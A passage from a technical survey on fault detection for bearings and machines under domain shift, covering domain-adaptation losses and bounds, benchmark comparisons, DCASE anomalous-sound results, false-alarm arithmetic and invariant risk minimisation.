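Nagaswetha and Pathak assumed a constant speed within each recording. If a shaft speeds up by 5% during a one-second window, a peak at 76 Hz spreads across almost 4 Hz, and peaks at its multiples spread further. With a tachometer, which registers each turn of the shaft, software can resample the signal by the shaft's true angle. Without one, software can estimate the speed from the vibration, and Nagaswetha and Pathak consider published methods accurate enough for the 1% requirement. Resampling cannot undo changes in the vibration's strength as the shaft passes through a resonance.

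Order tracking keeps a bearing's fault peaks at fixed orders, but nobody can calculate those orders if the maintenance records do not identify the bearing. A network trained on the Paderborn type would associate outer-ring damage with a peak at 3.05 orders and might miss one at 3.585. Healthy recordings help little, because a healthy bearing has no clear fault peaks to measure.

Combined faults put two sets of peaks into the same spectrum. A classifier that gives only one label will miss at least one fault unless its training included the combination as a class. Vieira and colleagues gave each fault type a separate yes-or-no output, so a model can report both. On the Hanoi data, their random forest averaged 0.81 after training on single and combined faults, and 0.75 after training on single faults alone. The smaller number of training bearings may explain part of that drop.

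## Adapting with unlabelled data from the target machine

Engineers can correct only the differences between machines that they know about, and they often don't know them all. But a target motor that has run for a month can supply thousands of unlabelled recordings, which unsupervised domain adaptation uses during training. The network learns the fault classes from labelled source recordings, while a second loss penalises it for computing different internal features for source and target recordings. If the features match, a classifier that works on the source may also work on the target.

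### Why matching features might help

The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier f that chooses between two classes,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + D + J

where R_S and R_T are its error rates on source and target. J is the best joint error, the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier of the same kind can reach. D is the divergence between the two sets of signals. To find it, take every pair of classifiers of that kind, compare how often the two disagree on source signals and on target signals, and keep the largest difference.

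To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to J. If f is wrong about a target signal, then either f* is also wrong about it or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. So R_T(f) is at most R_T(f*) + D + R_S(f) + R_S(f*), which equals R_S(f) + D + J. With a source error of 2%, a D of 0.30 and a J of 0.05, the target error is at most 37%.

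Ordinary training already reduces R_S, and nobody can measure J without target labels. D depends only on how often classifiers agree with each other, so unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate it. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) reports that results of this kind led most researchers to look for methods that reduce the divergence. But the bound is an upper limit, so a smaller D does not guarantee a smaller error. J also depends on the features, so changing them to reduce D can increase J.

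### The alignment losses

Most of these methods minimise a sum of the form

L = L_class(source) + β L_align(source, target)

in which L_class is the usual classification loss and β sets the strength of the alignment. They differ mainly in L_align.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares pairs of recordings. A kernel such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) is near 1 if two sets of features are close and near 0 if they are far apart. With s for source features and t for target features, the loss is

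MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 mean k(s, t)

The loss is zero when recordings from different machines are on average as alike as recordings from the same machine. It depends heavily on the width σ. If σ is very large, the loss measures little more than the difference between the two averages, and if σ is very small, nearly every pair of recordings counts as unrelated. Multi-kernel MMD uses several widths at once.

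*Correlation alignment* (CORAL) compares only how the features vary together. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of m features, the loss is

L_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4m²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. It is cheap to compute, but if the new sensor simply adds a constant to every feature, the loss stays at zero.

*Domain-adversarial training* (DANN) uses a second network, the domain classifier, in place of a fixed formula. The domain classifier learns to tell source features from target features, and the part of the main network that computes the features learns to make it fail. A gradient reversal layer sits between them. It passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −β on the way back. Each training step then changes the weights θ of the feature extractor to

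θ − η (∂L_class/∂θ − β ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where η is the step size. The first term improves the diagnosis and the second makes the domain classifier worse. Developers usually raise β gradually, because early on the features are still poor. One common schedule is β = (1 − e^(−10p))/(1 + e^(−10p)), where p runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. If the domain classifier ends up guessing, the features may match, or the domain classifier may just be too weak to find the difference.

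*Adaptive batch normalisation* (AdaBN) needs no extra loss term. Many networks scale each internal feature by its mean and standard deviation over the training data, and AdaBN recomputes these two numbers on target recordings. This resembles scaling by a healthy baseline, except that the target recordings may include faults.

All of these methods can match the overall distributions while mixing up the classes. *Class-aware methods* therefore try to match healthy data with healthy data and outer-ring damage with outer-ring damage. Because the target data has no labels, they rely on the network's predictions. DSAN applies MMD class by class, and CDAN gives the domain classifier the predictions as well as the features. *Self-training* treats confident predictions on the target as labels for more training. In both cases, wrong predictions early in training can reinforce themselves.

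DIRT-T, the method that did best in the machine test below, combines a domain classifier with several losses on the target predictions. One is the entropy

L_ent = −mean Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. For two classes it is 0.69 when the network is undecided and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. Minimising it moves the boundaries between classes away from places where target recordings are dense. A second loss, virtual adversarial training, looks for the tiny change to a signal that alters the prediction most, and penalises the alteration. DIRT-T also uses a teacher, an earlier or averaged version of the network that keeps the predictions from drifting too fast. These losses assume that each fault forms its own cluster, separated from the others by a gap. They do nothing to check that a cluster has the right label, and a network that confidently called every signal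 healthy would have an entropy of zero.

### How alignment can do harm

Han Zhao, Remi Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) gave a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Suppose each signal is a single number. Source signals are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ come from damaged bearings. Target signals are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ come from damaged bearings. A classifier that labels signals between −½ and 1½ as damaged makes no errors on either machine.

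If the network now adds 1 to every source signal and subtracts 1 from every target signal, both sets lie evenly between 0 and 1 and are perfectly aligned. But damaged bearings are in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. A classifier that makes no errors on the source therefore gets every target signal wrong, and for any classifier that uses these features, the two error rates add up to 100%. D has fallen to zero, but J has risen from zero to one. Something similar could happen with the Paderborn bearings, where inner-ring damage at 900 rpm produces a peak within 3% of the outer-ring peak at 1,500 rpm.

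In this example half of the bearings are damaged on both machines. When the shares differ, alignment causes trouble even if it never confuses two classes by accident. Suppose that half of the recordings from the rig contain a fault, but only 2% of those from the field. If the features have exactly the same distribution on both, the network has to flag the same share q of each. A classifier's error rate is never smaller than the gap between the share it flags and the share that is really faulty, so

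R_S ≥ |q − 0.50| and R_T ≥ |q − 0.02|

and the two error rates add up to at least 0.48. A network that makes no errors on the rig flags half of the field recordings. At least 48% of its outputs in the field are then wrong, and at most one alarm in 25 is genuine. The imaginary detector from the first section, which catches 95% of faults and passes 90% of healthy bearings, would be wrong only about 10% of the time without any adaptation. Han Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound of the same kind.

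Real alignment is never perfect, and a developer can choose a small β, so the damage is usually less than this, but it does show up in experiments. Lalou and colleagues built artificial datasets, each with a different kind of shift, and compared 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features instead of training a deep network. When only the class shares changed, a classifier without adaptation was 85% accurate, and the methods that map source data onto the target scored 57–73%. When the signals of each class changed instead, the same methods raised accuracy from 66% to 76–82%. A developer with only unlabelled target data can't tell which of these two shifts has occurred.

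One remedy is to estimate the share of faults in the field. If the detector above flags a share q of the field recordings, and a share π of them are really faulty, then q = 0.95π + 0.10(1 − π), which gives

π = (q − 0.10) / 0.85

With 2% faults, the detector flags 11.7% and the formula returns 2%. However, the formula assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates are the same on both machines, which is what the engineer doubts. If the false-alarm rate is 12% on the field machine instead of 10%, the estimate more than doubles, to 4.3%.

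If maintenance records show that about 2% of bearings are faulty, an engineer can sample the source data for the alignment loss in the same proportion. A batch of 64 recordings then contains about one fault, which is very little to align.

### What tests on machines found

In *Applications of Unsupervised Deep Transfer Learning to Intelligent Fault Diagnosis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on five machinery datasets. They gave every method the same four-layer CNN, ran each test five times, and reported both the accuracy at the end of training and the best accuracy reached during it.

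In their main Paderborn test, the network had to identify which of 13 naturally damaged bearings had produced a recording. The same 13 bearings supplied both the source and the target data, so learning each bearing's signature, a shortcut in other studies, was the correct solution here. The windows were also only 16 milliseconds long, little more than the 13 milliseconds between two outer-ring shocks at 1,500 rpm, so the networks could hardly measure how often the shocks came.

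A smaller test, closer to real use, moved models between two groups of bearings that had no bearing in common. It had three classes of artificial damage, which was made with an electric engraver in one group and by spark erosion or drilling in the other. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last pass. The first three columns show moves from the standard Paderborn setting with spectra as input, and the last two show the average of both directions between the groups of bearings.

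| Method | Lower torque | Lower radial force | Lower speed | New bearings, spectrum | New bearings, waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 90.9 | 57.1 | 21.0 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| AdaBN | 89.1 | 57.1 | 24.2 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| Multi-kernel MMD | 93.6 | 75.0 | 30.4 | 49.2 | 32.9 |
| Joint MMD (features and predictions) | 95.0 | 77.4 | 33.3 | 45.5 | 33.2 |
| CORAL | 66.5 | 50.8 | 19.5 | 34.8 | 34.0 |
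| DANN | 93.7 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 54.5 | 34.3 |
| CDAN | 94.7 | 79.5 | 35.5 | 50.9 | 35.0 |

On known bearings, alignment helped a good deal when the radial force changed. When the speed changed, DANN nearly doubled accuracy, but only to 40%, and an engineer can correct for speed with a formula. On new bearings, DANN raised accuracy by 8 points with spectra as input. With waveforms as input, all five alignment losses reduced accuracy by 6 to 8 points, to about the level of random guessing among three classes.

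Nearly all of that loss occurred in one direction, from engraved to eroded or drilled damage. The class proportions may also have changed, because the first group had one bearing in each class, while the second had two with slight outer-ring damage and one in each of the other two classes.

If every bearing supplied the same number of recordings, slight outer-ring damage made up a third of the first group and half of the second. With perfect alignment, the two error rates would then add up to at least 17%, by the same argument as for the rig and the field.

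CORAL did badly almost everywhere. On recordings from Jiangnan University (JNU), it lowered accuracy from 90% to 57%, but on CWRU spectra it raised accuracy from 81% to 94%, the best result of any method. Much of this may be because Zhao and colleagues used the same untuned schedule for β with every loss. The choice of input mattered about as much as the choice of method. Over all 12 moves between Paderborn settings, switching from waveforms to spectra raised the accuracy of the unadapted model from 33% to 44%, while DANN on waveforms reached 47%.

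Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022), in *ADATIME*, tested 11 methods more fairly by trying 100 combinations of settings for each. Their Paderborn task had three classes and used the four operating conditions as domains. Macro-F1 (multiplied by 100) was 72.5 without adaptation and 99.4 for a network trained on labelled target data. DIRT-T reached 91.3 with settings chosen on source data alone, which seems to close 70% of the gap.

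The gap probably concerns known bearings only. The paper doesn't list the bearings, but Lessmeier and colleagues ran every one of them under all four conditions, and Ragab and colleagues divided the data at random within each condition, so the same bearings almost certainly supplied the source, unlabelled target and test data. The 99.4 then resembles the AUROC of 0.99 that Vieira and colleagues measured on known Paderborn bearings, where the same network scored 0.54 on new ones. Both comparisons of operating conditions also favour alignment because each bearing has the same number of recordings under every condition, so the proportion of each class hardly changes.

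DIRT-T's lead comes almost entirely from two of the ten moves between conditions that Ragab and colleagues tested. Both moves had the same target condition, on which nearly all methods did poorly. It is probably the 900 rpm setting, since changes of speed do so much harm elsewhere. DIRT-T averaged 78 on these two moves, and the next best method, MMDA, averaged 43. On the other eight, DIRT-T averaged 94.7 and MMDA 94.4. DIRT-T's score on one of the two hard moves also had a standard deviation of 20 over three runs.

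### Choosing a model without target labels

A developer has to choose both β and the step size, and often when to stop training, without target labels to check the results against. Many researchers have used target labels for these choices anyway. According to Ragab and colleagues, the original papers on at least five of the 11 methods they cover did so, which makes the published scores too optimistic for anyone who has no labels.

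The simplest rule that needs no target labels is to pick the settings with the lowest loss on held-out source data. It favours networks that do well on the source, even if they have not adapted to the target at all.

*Deep embedded validation* (DEV) tries to estimate the target loss from source data by giving more weight to source recordings that resemble the target. The weight for features z is

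w(z) = p_T(z) / p_S(z)

which DEV estimates with a small classifier that learns to tell the two domains apart. The average of w(z) times the source loss equals the target loss if the same features have the same meaning on both machines, and if the source covers everything that occurs on the target. DEV adds a correction that makes the estimate less variable.

Successful alignment makes this estimate unreliable. If the features match perfectly, every weight is 1 and DEV returns the source loss. In the example with 50% faults on the rig and 2% in the field, DEV would estimate almost no error for a network that is wrong about half the time.

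Ragab and colleagues compared both rules with two that use target labels. One uses five labelled recordings per class (15 in total for Paderborn), and the other uses the labels of the whole target test set, which nobody would have in practice. The table gives macro-F1 on the Paderborn task, where the network without adaptation scored 72.5.

| Method | Chosen by source loss | Chosen by DEV | Chosen with 15 target labels | Chosen with all target test labels |
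|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRT-T | 91.3 | 87.4 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| MMDA (MMD, CORAL and entropy) | 84.2 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| DANN | 80.9 | 82.0 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| Deep CORAL | 80.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| DDC (MMD) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| CDAN | 72.4 | 78.3 | 64.9 | 84.6 |
| DSAN | 52.6 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 81.7 |

CDAN ranked third of the 11 methods when all the target labels were used for model selection. When the source loss was used instead, it ranked tenth and did no better than no adaptation. DSAN scored 20 points below no adaptation when selected by source loss, but 8 points above it when selected by DEV. Fifteen labels were too few to guide selection reliably, and for CDAN they led to a worse choice than either label-free rule. On a sleep dataset in the same study, DIRT-T ranked second when selected by source loss and last when selected by DEV.

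With a tuned weight, CORAL scored 7.5 points higher than no adaptation here, which supports the suspicion that its settings caused its poor results in the earlier study.

Lalou and colleagues tested more selection rules on images, text, tables and brain signals, but not on machines. For each rule, they measured the correlation between its score and the true accuracy on the target. Circular validation had the highest correlation, at 0.71. This method adapts a model from source to target, uses the predicted target labels to adapt back to the source, and checks how many of the source labels it recovers. A weighted source accuracy similar to DEV, but without its variance correction, had a correlation of 0.56. DEV and two rules based on how confident or how well clustered the predictions are had correlations of 0.06 or less.

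The poor result for DEV is compatible with its usefulness on Paderborn, because Lalou and colleagues pooled many methods and datasets, while Ragab and colleagues compared settings of one method on one dataset. Even under circular validation, one of the better rules, a score close to 1 went with true accuracies from 50% to 100%. Choosing settings without target labels lowered some methods' accuracy by up to 10%.

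Simple methods were less affected. Across the real datasets, the two with the best average rank were the shallow version of CORAL and a linear form of optimal transport, which maps the source distribution onto the target while moving the data as little as possible. Both only rescale and rotate the features, and have few settings to get wrong. Their gains were modest, and on the artificial data where the class proportions changed, they too did worse than no adaptation, at 70% for CORAL and 73% for optimal transport. An engineer who has to adapt without labels could reasonably start with one of these if the mix of faults is likely to be similar in the source and target data.

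### Classes that only one machine has

A factory motor may never develop some of the faults in the source data, and may develop others that the source lacks. Both cases break the assumption that the two machines share the same classes.

Missing classes are an extreme form of label shift. Zhao and colleagues tested the PADA method, which gives less weight to source classes that seem absent from the target, on CWRU recordings with ten source classes. When the target had eight of the ten, PADA was still 96 to 97% accurate at the end of training. With only two of the ten, it ended at 36% on one move between loads and 74% on another. Accuracy on these two moves had peaked at 89% and 99% during training, but knowing when to stop would have required target labels.

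The model needs a way to label faults that the source lacks as "unknown". Another method in the same study recognised 78% of the recordings from unknown classes at its best point in training, but 23% by the end. These tests also reused the same CWRU bearings at different loads, which is easier than moving to another machine.

Later comparisons use the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on shared classes, A_C, and on unknown ones, A_U:

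H = 2 A_C A_U / (A_C + A_U)

A model with 90% accuracy on the shared classes but only 10% on the unknown ones scores 18%, so a model that misses most new faults can't score well. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, each with four types of network, on two datasets of human movement and one of sleep recordings. Most methods often scored below 50%, even though the team had chosen the methods' settings using target labels from other pairs of domains. The best method, UniJDOT, which sets its threshold for "unknown" from the data instead of using a fixed value, reached 64.6% on one of the movement datasets.

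The threshold was a weak point in a follow-up on source-free adaptation, where the developer has the trained model and unlabelled target data but no longer has the source data. For example, a manufacturer could supply a diagnostic model but keep its recordings private. Most such methods label an input "unknown" when the model's highest class probability is below a fixed threshold. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, varied this threshold from low to high. On photographs, a wide range of values worked about equally well. On movement data, the H-score of a CNN rose slowly up to a threshold of 0.9 and then dropped abruptly to zero. With two large pretrained networks as feature extractors, the H-score was close to zero for most thresholds and high only in a narrow range. The best threshold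 also differed between pairs of people, so the best value for one pair did not reliably predict the best value for another.

The team plotted how confident the adapted model was on the unlabelled target data and used a standard formula to find the confidence value that best separates two groups. This usually helped. With a pretrained network called Mantis, one method's H-score on movement data rose from 8.5% to 59.6%. With another, Chronos, the same method's score fell by 15 points on the second movement collection. UniJDOT, which keeps the source data, reached 82.5% with Mantis and beat the source-free methods in most comparisons, but not in all of those on sleep data.

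None of these recordings comes from a machine, and the automatic threshold may work less well on machines. Mussard and colleagues removed one class from each side, so the data always included a sizeable group of unknown recordings. A healthy motor may produce no unknown recordings for years. The formula would still divide its recordings into two groups, and the model would label some of the healthy ones as an unknown fault.

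## When the target machine has supplied only healthy data

Bearings last a long time and staff replace many of them before they fail, so unlabelled recordings from a factory often contain no faults. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) describes fleets in which a few machines have complete records up to failure and many others have only healthy ones. Alignment then has no target faults to match, and it can match the source's faults to the target's healthy recordings instead.

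An engineer can use anomaly detection, which needs no fault examples. A model learns what the machine's healthy signal is like, and software raises an alarm when a recording differs too much from it. The engineer can also take a fault classifier trained on data from a machine that has failed and correct it using the target's healthy recordings. There is far more evidence on anomaly detection, thanks to a yearly public competition.

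### The DCASE machine-sound challenge

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a series of sound-recognition contests. Since 2020, one of its tasks has been to detect faulty machines by sound after training on healthy sound only. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. For each type of machine, teams receive 990 healthy clips from a source condition and 10 from a target condition, which may differ from the source in speed, load, temperature, microphone position or background noise. The two "domains" are therefore different conditions for the same type of machine.

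The test clips come from both conditions but aren't labelled by condition, so a single threshold has to serve both. Half of the clips are recordings of faulty machines. The final test also uses types of machine that are missing from the development data, so teams cannot tune their systems on examples of those machines' faults. In 2026 these were a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a blower with a dust collector. The organisers recorded them in a laboratory and added factory and suburban noise through loudspeakers.

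Ten clips are far fewer than a motor produces in a month, so the test is closer to the first hours after a motor changes speed or load.

The official score is the harmonic mean of three measures across all machines: the AUROC on the source, the AUROC on the target, and a partial AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Random guessing scores 50% on each measure.

### The baseline and its Mahalanobis variant

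The organisers supply an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Software turns each clip into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and joins five successive time steps into a vector ψ of 640 numbers. Training on healthy clips brings the rebuilt vector r(ψ) as close as possible to ψ. The anomaly score of a clip with K such vectors is the average squared error:

A = (1/640K) Σ ‖ψₖ − r(ψₖ)‖²

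Training never adjusts the network to rebuild unfamiliar sounds, so a fault should raise the error. An unfamiliar healthy condition can raise it too.

The Mahalanobis variant uses the same network but judges the error e = ψ − r(ψ) against its usual variation. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors on healthy clips, the distance is based on

eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

which gives less weight to an error in a direction where healthy clips also vary a lot. The software computes one distance with the source's Σ and another with the target's, and keeps the smaller, so a healthy target clip can score low even if it is unusual by the source's standard. However, Σ has 205,120 distinct entries, and only ten clips are available to estimate the target's version.

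### How a score can fall below chance

On a toy car in the 2026 development data, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 76% on the source and 38% on the target, where random guessing would give about 50%.

The organisers calculate the target AUROC by comparing healthy target clips with faulty clips from both conditions. About 99% of the training clips came from the source, so a healthy target clip can be harder to reconstruct than a faulty source clip and get a higher anomaly score, which lowers the AUROC.

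A simple model reproduces both numbers. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, that a fault adds f to the score, and that the target condition adds m. If half of the faulty clips come from each condition, then

AUROC on source = ½ [ Φ(f/√2) + Φ((f + m)/√2) ]

AUROC on target = ½ [ Φ(f/√2) + Φ((f − m)/√2) ]

With f = 0.32 and m = 1.68, these come to 76% and 38%. The change of condition would then affect the score about five times as much as a fault does. If the model is right, the 76% also overstates how well the score detects faults, because half of the faulty clips used to compute it score high just because they are target clips. Within either condition alone, the AUROC would be only 59%.

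The Mahalanobis variant raised the toy car's target AUROC to 53% and left the source AUROC at 77%. On a valve, it lowered both AUROCs to 57%, from 68% and 69%. Its official score was higher than the other baseline's in the 2025 final test (56.5 against 54.4) but lower in 2026 (54.8 against 59.8). Without faulty recordings, an engineer cannot tell which version suits a new machine.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

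The 2025 challenge received 119 systems from 35 teams. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 teams beat both baselines overall, but only four beat them on both source and target AUROC. Among the top 20 teams, a higher AUROC on one domain tended to go with a lower one on the other. This can happen as in the model above, where subtracting a constant from every target score raises the target AUROC and lowers the source AUROC without making any fault easier to detect within its own condition.

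The winner in DCASE (2025) scored 61.6, with an AUROC of 90% on a screw feeder but 44% on a toy remote-controlled car. In DCASE (2026), the winner scored 70.2 and the next team 65.5. The machines differ between years, and even the unchanged plain autoencoder scored 5.4 points higher in 2026. But the winner's lead over the better baseline also grew, from 5.1 to 10.4 points, and the 2026 winner's AUROC was between 68 and 89% on all five new machines.

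The balance between the two conditions varied widely among the other 2026 entries. The table gives harmonic means over the five machines, in per cent.

| 2026 system, by overall rank | Official score | AUROC on source | AUROC on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 64.4 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| 11th | 63.7 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| 19th | 62.6 | 71.4 | 59.6 |
| 37th | 61.4 | 56.0 | 73.9 |
| 58th | 60.3 | 74.8 | 52.4 |
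| 68th (plain autoencoder) | 59.8 | 66.1 | 57.3 |
| 137th (Mahalanobis variant) | 54.8 | 60.9 | 49.9 |

The gap between source and target scores was 4 to 5 points for the two highest-ranked systems in the table and 22 points for the one in 58th place. On the toy drone alone, the 58th-place system scored 78% in the source condition and 30% in the target condition. Some systems scored higher on the target than on the source.

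### What the best entries had in common

Many leading entries start from a network pretrained on general audio. The 2026 winner averaged three subsystems built on one such network, BEATs. The network turns each clip into features, and a common anomaly score is the distance d from those features to the features of the nearest healthy training clip. This score suits the uneven data because a healthy target clip scores low if it closely matches just one of the ten target training clips.

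Ten clips are still spread more thinly than 990, so healthy target clips tend to lie farther from their nearest match. Local-density normalisation corrects for this:

score(x) = min over healthy clips y of d(x, y) / d̄(y)

where d̄(y) is the average distance from y to its own nearest neighbours. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, tested it on five years of DCASE data. With BEATs features, it raised the average of the AUROC and partial AUROC from 64.5 to 67.3%.

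Several teams, including those in first, fourth and fifth place in 2025, also fine-tuned the pretrained network to recognise the domain or operating condition of healthy clips. This task needs no fault recordings, and it favours features of the machine over those of the background noise. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *THUEE System for DCASE 2025 Anomalous Sound Detection Challenge* that fine-tuning on all six DCASE machine-sound datasets helped significantly.

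None of these ingredients is essential. In 2025, the second-place team used pretrained networks without fine-tuning them, and the third-place team trained a small network from scratch. Systems that needed more computation did not reliably score higher. Teams also used the extra recordings of noise or clean machine sound that the organisers supplied that year, either to vary the training data or to train a noise-removal step.

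Choosing among these options for a new machine is still hard because good development scores in 2025 did not predict good final scores. In an extreme case from 2026, the eventual winner had an AUROC of 58% on the development fan, while a system that finished 140th had 92%.

### Setting the threshold

The official score depends only on how a system ranks the clips, but a factory needs a threshold. Teams also submitted yes-or-no decisions, and many were useless. In 2025, the Mahalanobis baseline flagged every clip from all eight machines. In 2026, the systems in 29th and 32nd place used thresholds that about 5% and 10% of healthy training clips should exceed, and both flagged every test clip.

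A likely reason is that a system gives unusually low scores to the clips it was trained on. Healthy clips held out of training would give a fairer threshold, but a team with only ten target clips can hardly spare any.

### Does the detector need to know the machine?

A machine's signature can mislead a fault classifier, but an anomaly detector needs some form of it to compare each recording with the right machine's healthy sound. DCASE supplies the machine's identity with each recording, but in a factory one microphone may pick up several machines.

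Wilkinghoff and colleagues removed this information by mixing the test clips of 7 to 21 machines. Where a system had a separate score s_m for each machine m, they took the smallest:

s(x) = min over m of s_m(x)

This treats the clip as coming from whichever machine's healthy sound fits it best. They then measured how much of the performance above chance disappeared:

loss = 1 − (A_unknown − 0.5) / (A_known − 0.5)

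where A is the average of the AUROC and partial AUROC.

| Type of system | A with machine known | A with machine unknown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to tell machines and conditions apart | 66.0–70.8% | 65.8–70.4% | 2–3% |
| Pretrained features without further training | 64.5–68.7% | 63.0–67.3% | 5–14% |
| One autoencoder per machine | 56.7% | 55.4% | 20% |

The autoencoder lost 20% of its performance above chance, but that was only 1.3 points because it had scored little above chance to begin with. Local-density normalisation made systems worse at identifying the right machine but better at finding faults. With it, BEATs features scored 65.4% on unidentified machines, compared with 64.5% on identified machines without it. Every machine in this test had supplied healthy training clips, so the results show the effect of missing labels, but not how a detector would perform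 on a machine it has no data from.

### Transferring faults from another machine

An anomaly detector responds to any change, including harmless ones. A classifier trained on another machine's faults could be more selective, if those faults look similar on the target.

Wang and colleagues propose such a method. They combine DANN and MMD, the alignment losses described earlier, with an extra loss on the target's healthy windows:

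L_healthy = −mean ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of a fault. It penalises the network for every healthy target window that it considers faulty. If an alarm requires p ≥ 0.5, the false-alarm rate on those windows cannot exceed L_healthy / ln 2. Wang and colleagues point out that this is no guarantee for later healthy windows, and that nothing comparable limits missed faults, because the target has supplied none.

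They tested the method on one pair of bearings. Both ran to failure on the same rig at 4,200 rpm, but they were of different types and carried different radial loads. The team used the last 40 seconds of each recording. They trained on the first 8 of the target's 40 seconds as healthy data and assumed the fault began at 20 seconds. Each window's label gives the bearing's condition two seconds later, so about two thirds of the test windows count as faulty.

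| Method | Recall (share of faulty windows flagged) | Precision (share of alarms that are genuine) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| MMD | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| DANN | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| DANN, MMD and the healthy-target loss | 0.71 | 0.9997 | 0.83 |
| An alarm on every window | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The best F1 is only 0.03 above that of a detector that always raises an alarm. Precision is stronger evidence for the method. Judging by the figures, the extra loss cut the false-alarm rate from about 13% to 0.04% and lowered recall by 3 points. But the healthy part of the test lasted only about ten seconds and came directly after the training data, so it is little guide to the false-alarm rate a month later.

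Wang and colleagues also added artificial interference at fixed frequencies. The other methods then flagged nearly every window. The new method kept its recall above 0.9, but fewer than half of its alarms were genuine. When the researchers instead added strong random noise to the healthy target data, plain DANN did better in one setting, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.71 for the new method. The new method therefore depends on clean healthy recordings. The tests also used only a single pair of bearings on one rig, so they cannot show how well it would work between two factories.

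### How many alarms are genuine

Both approaches face the same arithmetic in use. If a share π of windows is faulty, and the detector flags a share d of the faulty windows and a share a of the healthy ones, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Suppose that 0.1% of windows are faulty and that the detector catches 90% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 windows, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

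Contest results look much weaker when faults are as rare as they are in the field. On the toy drone, the 2026 winner caught 47% of faults and 73% of its alarms were genuine, but half of the test clips were faulty. If only 0.1% of clips were faulty, the same error rates would make fewer than one alarm in 300 genuine. The partial AUROC, which is meant to reward low false-alarm rates, covers rates up to 10%, about a hundred times too high for faults this rare.

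Wang and colleagues' extra loss term is easier to justify when faults are rare. They calculate that, with the share of faults in their test set, it is worth using if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed faulty window. If only 0.1% of windows were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, it would be worth using even if a false alarm cost only 1/4,000 as much as a missed faulty window.

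A fault usually persists, so an engineer can also wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million and detection from 90% to 73%. In practice, a pump starting up nearby can affect every window for an hour, and false alarms then fall by much less.

Healthy data are at least enough to measure the false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarm on n independent healthy windows, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% takes about 3,300 such windows, while ten clips without an alarm show only that it is below 26%. A motor that has run for months can supply enough windows, provided those months covered the speeds and loads at which the detector will be used.

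## Training for machines never seen

A newly installed motor has no past recordings, so a fault detector that has to work on the first day must be trained entirely on other machines. This is called domain generalisation. A network trained on only one machine cannot distinguish the signs of a fault from the peculiarities of that machine. With signals from several machines, labelled with the machine that produced them, a developer can look for cues that relate to the fault in the same way on all of them.

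### What a second machine reveals

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise the grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which hides the difference between countries.

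The same thing can happen with bearings. Suppose half the recordings from each of two rigs come from damaged bearings, and a network can use two cues that err independently. Cue u is right in 75% of recordings on both rigs, and cue v is right in 90% on rig A and 80% on rig B. When the cues disagree, v is right more often on both rigs, so a classifier trained on the pooled data follows v. Its average error is 15%, compared with 25% for u. If v is right in only 10% of recordings on a third machine and u is still right in 75%, the classifier's error there is 90%, while using u would give 25%.

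### Objectives that use the domain labels

Let R_e(f) be the loss of network f on source machine e. With equal amounts of data from each machine, pooled ERM minimises the average of these losses. Each alternative uses the machine labels in a different way.

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the network into features Φ and a classifier w on top of them. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best classifier on Φ for each machine separately

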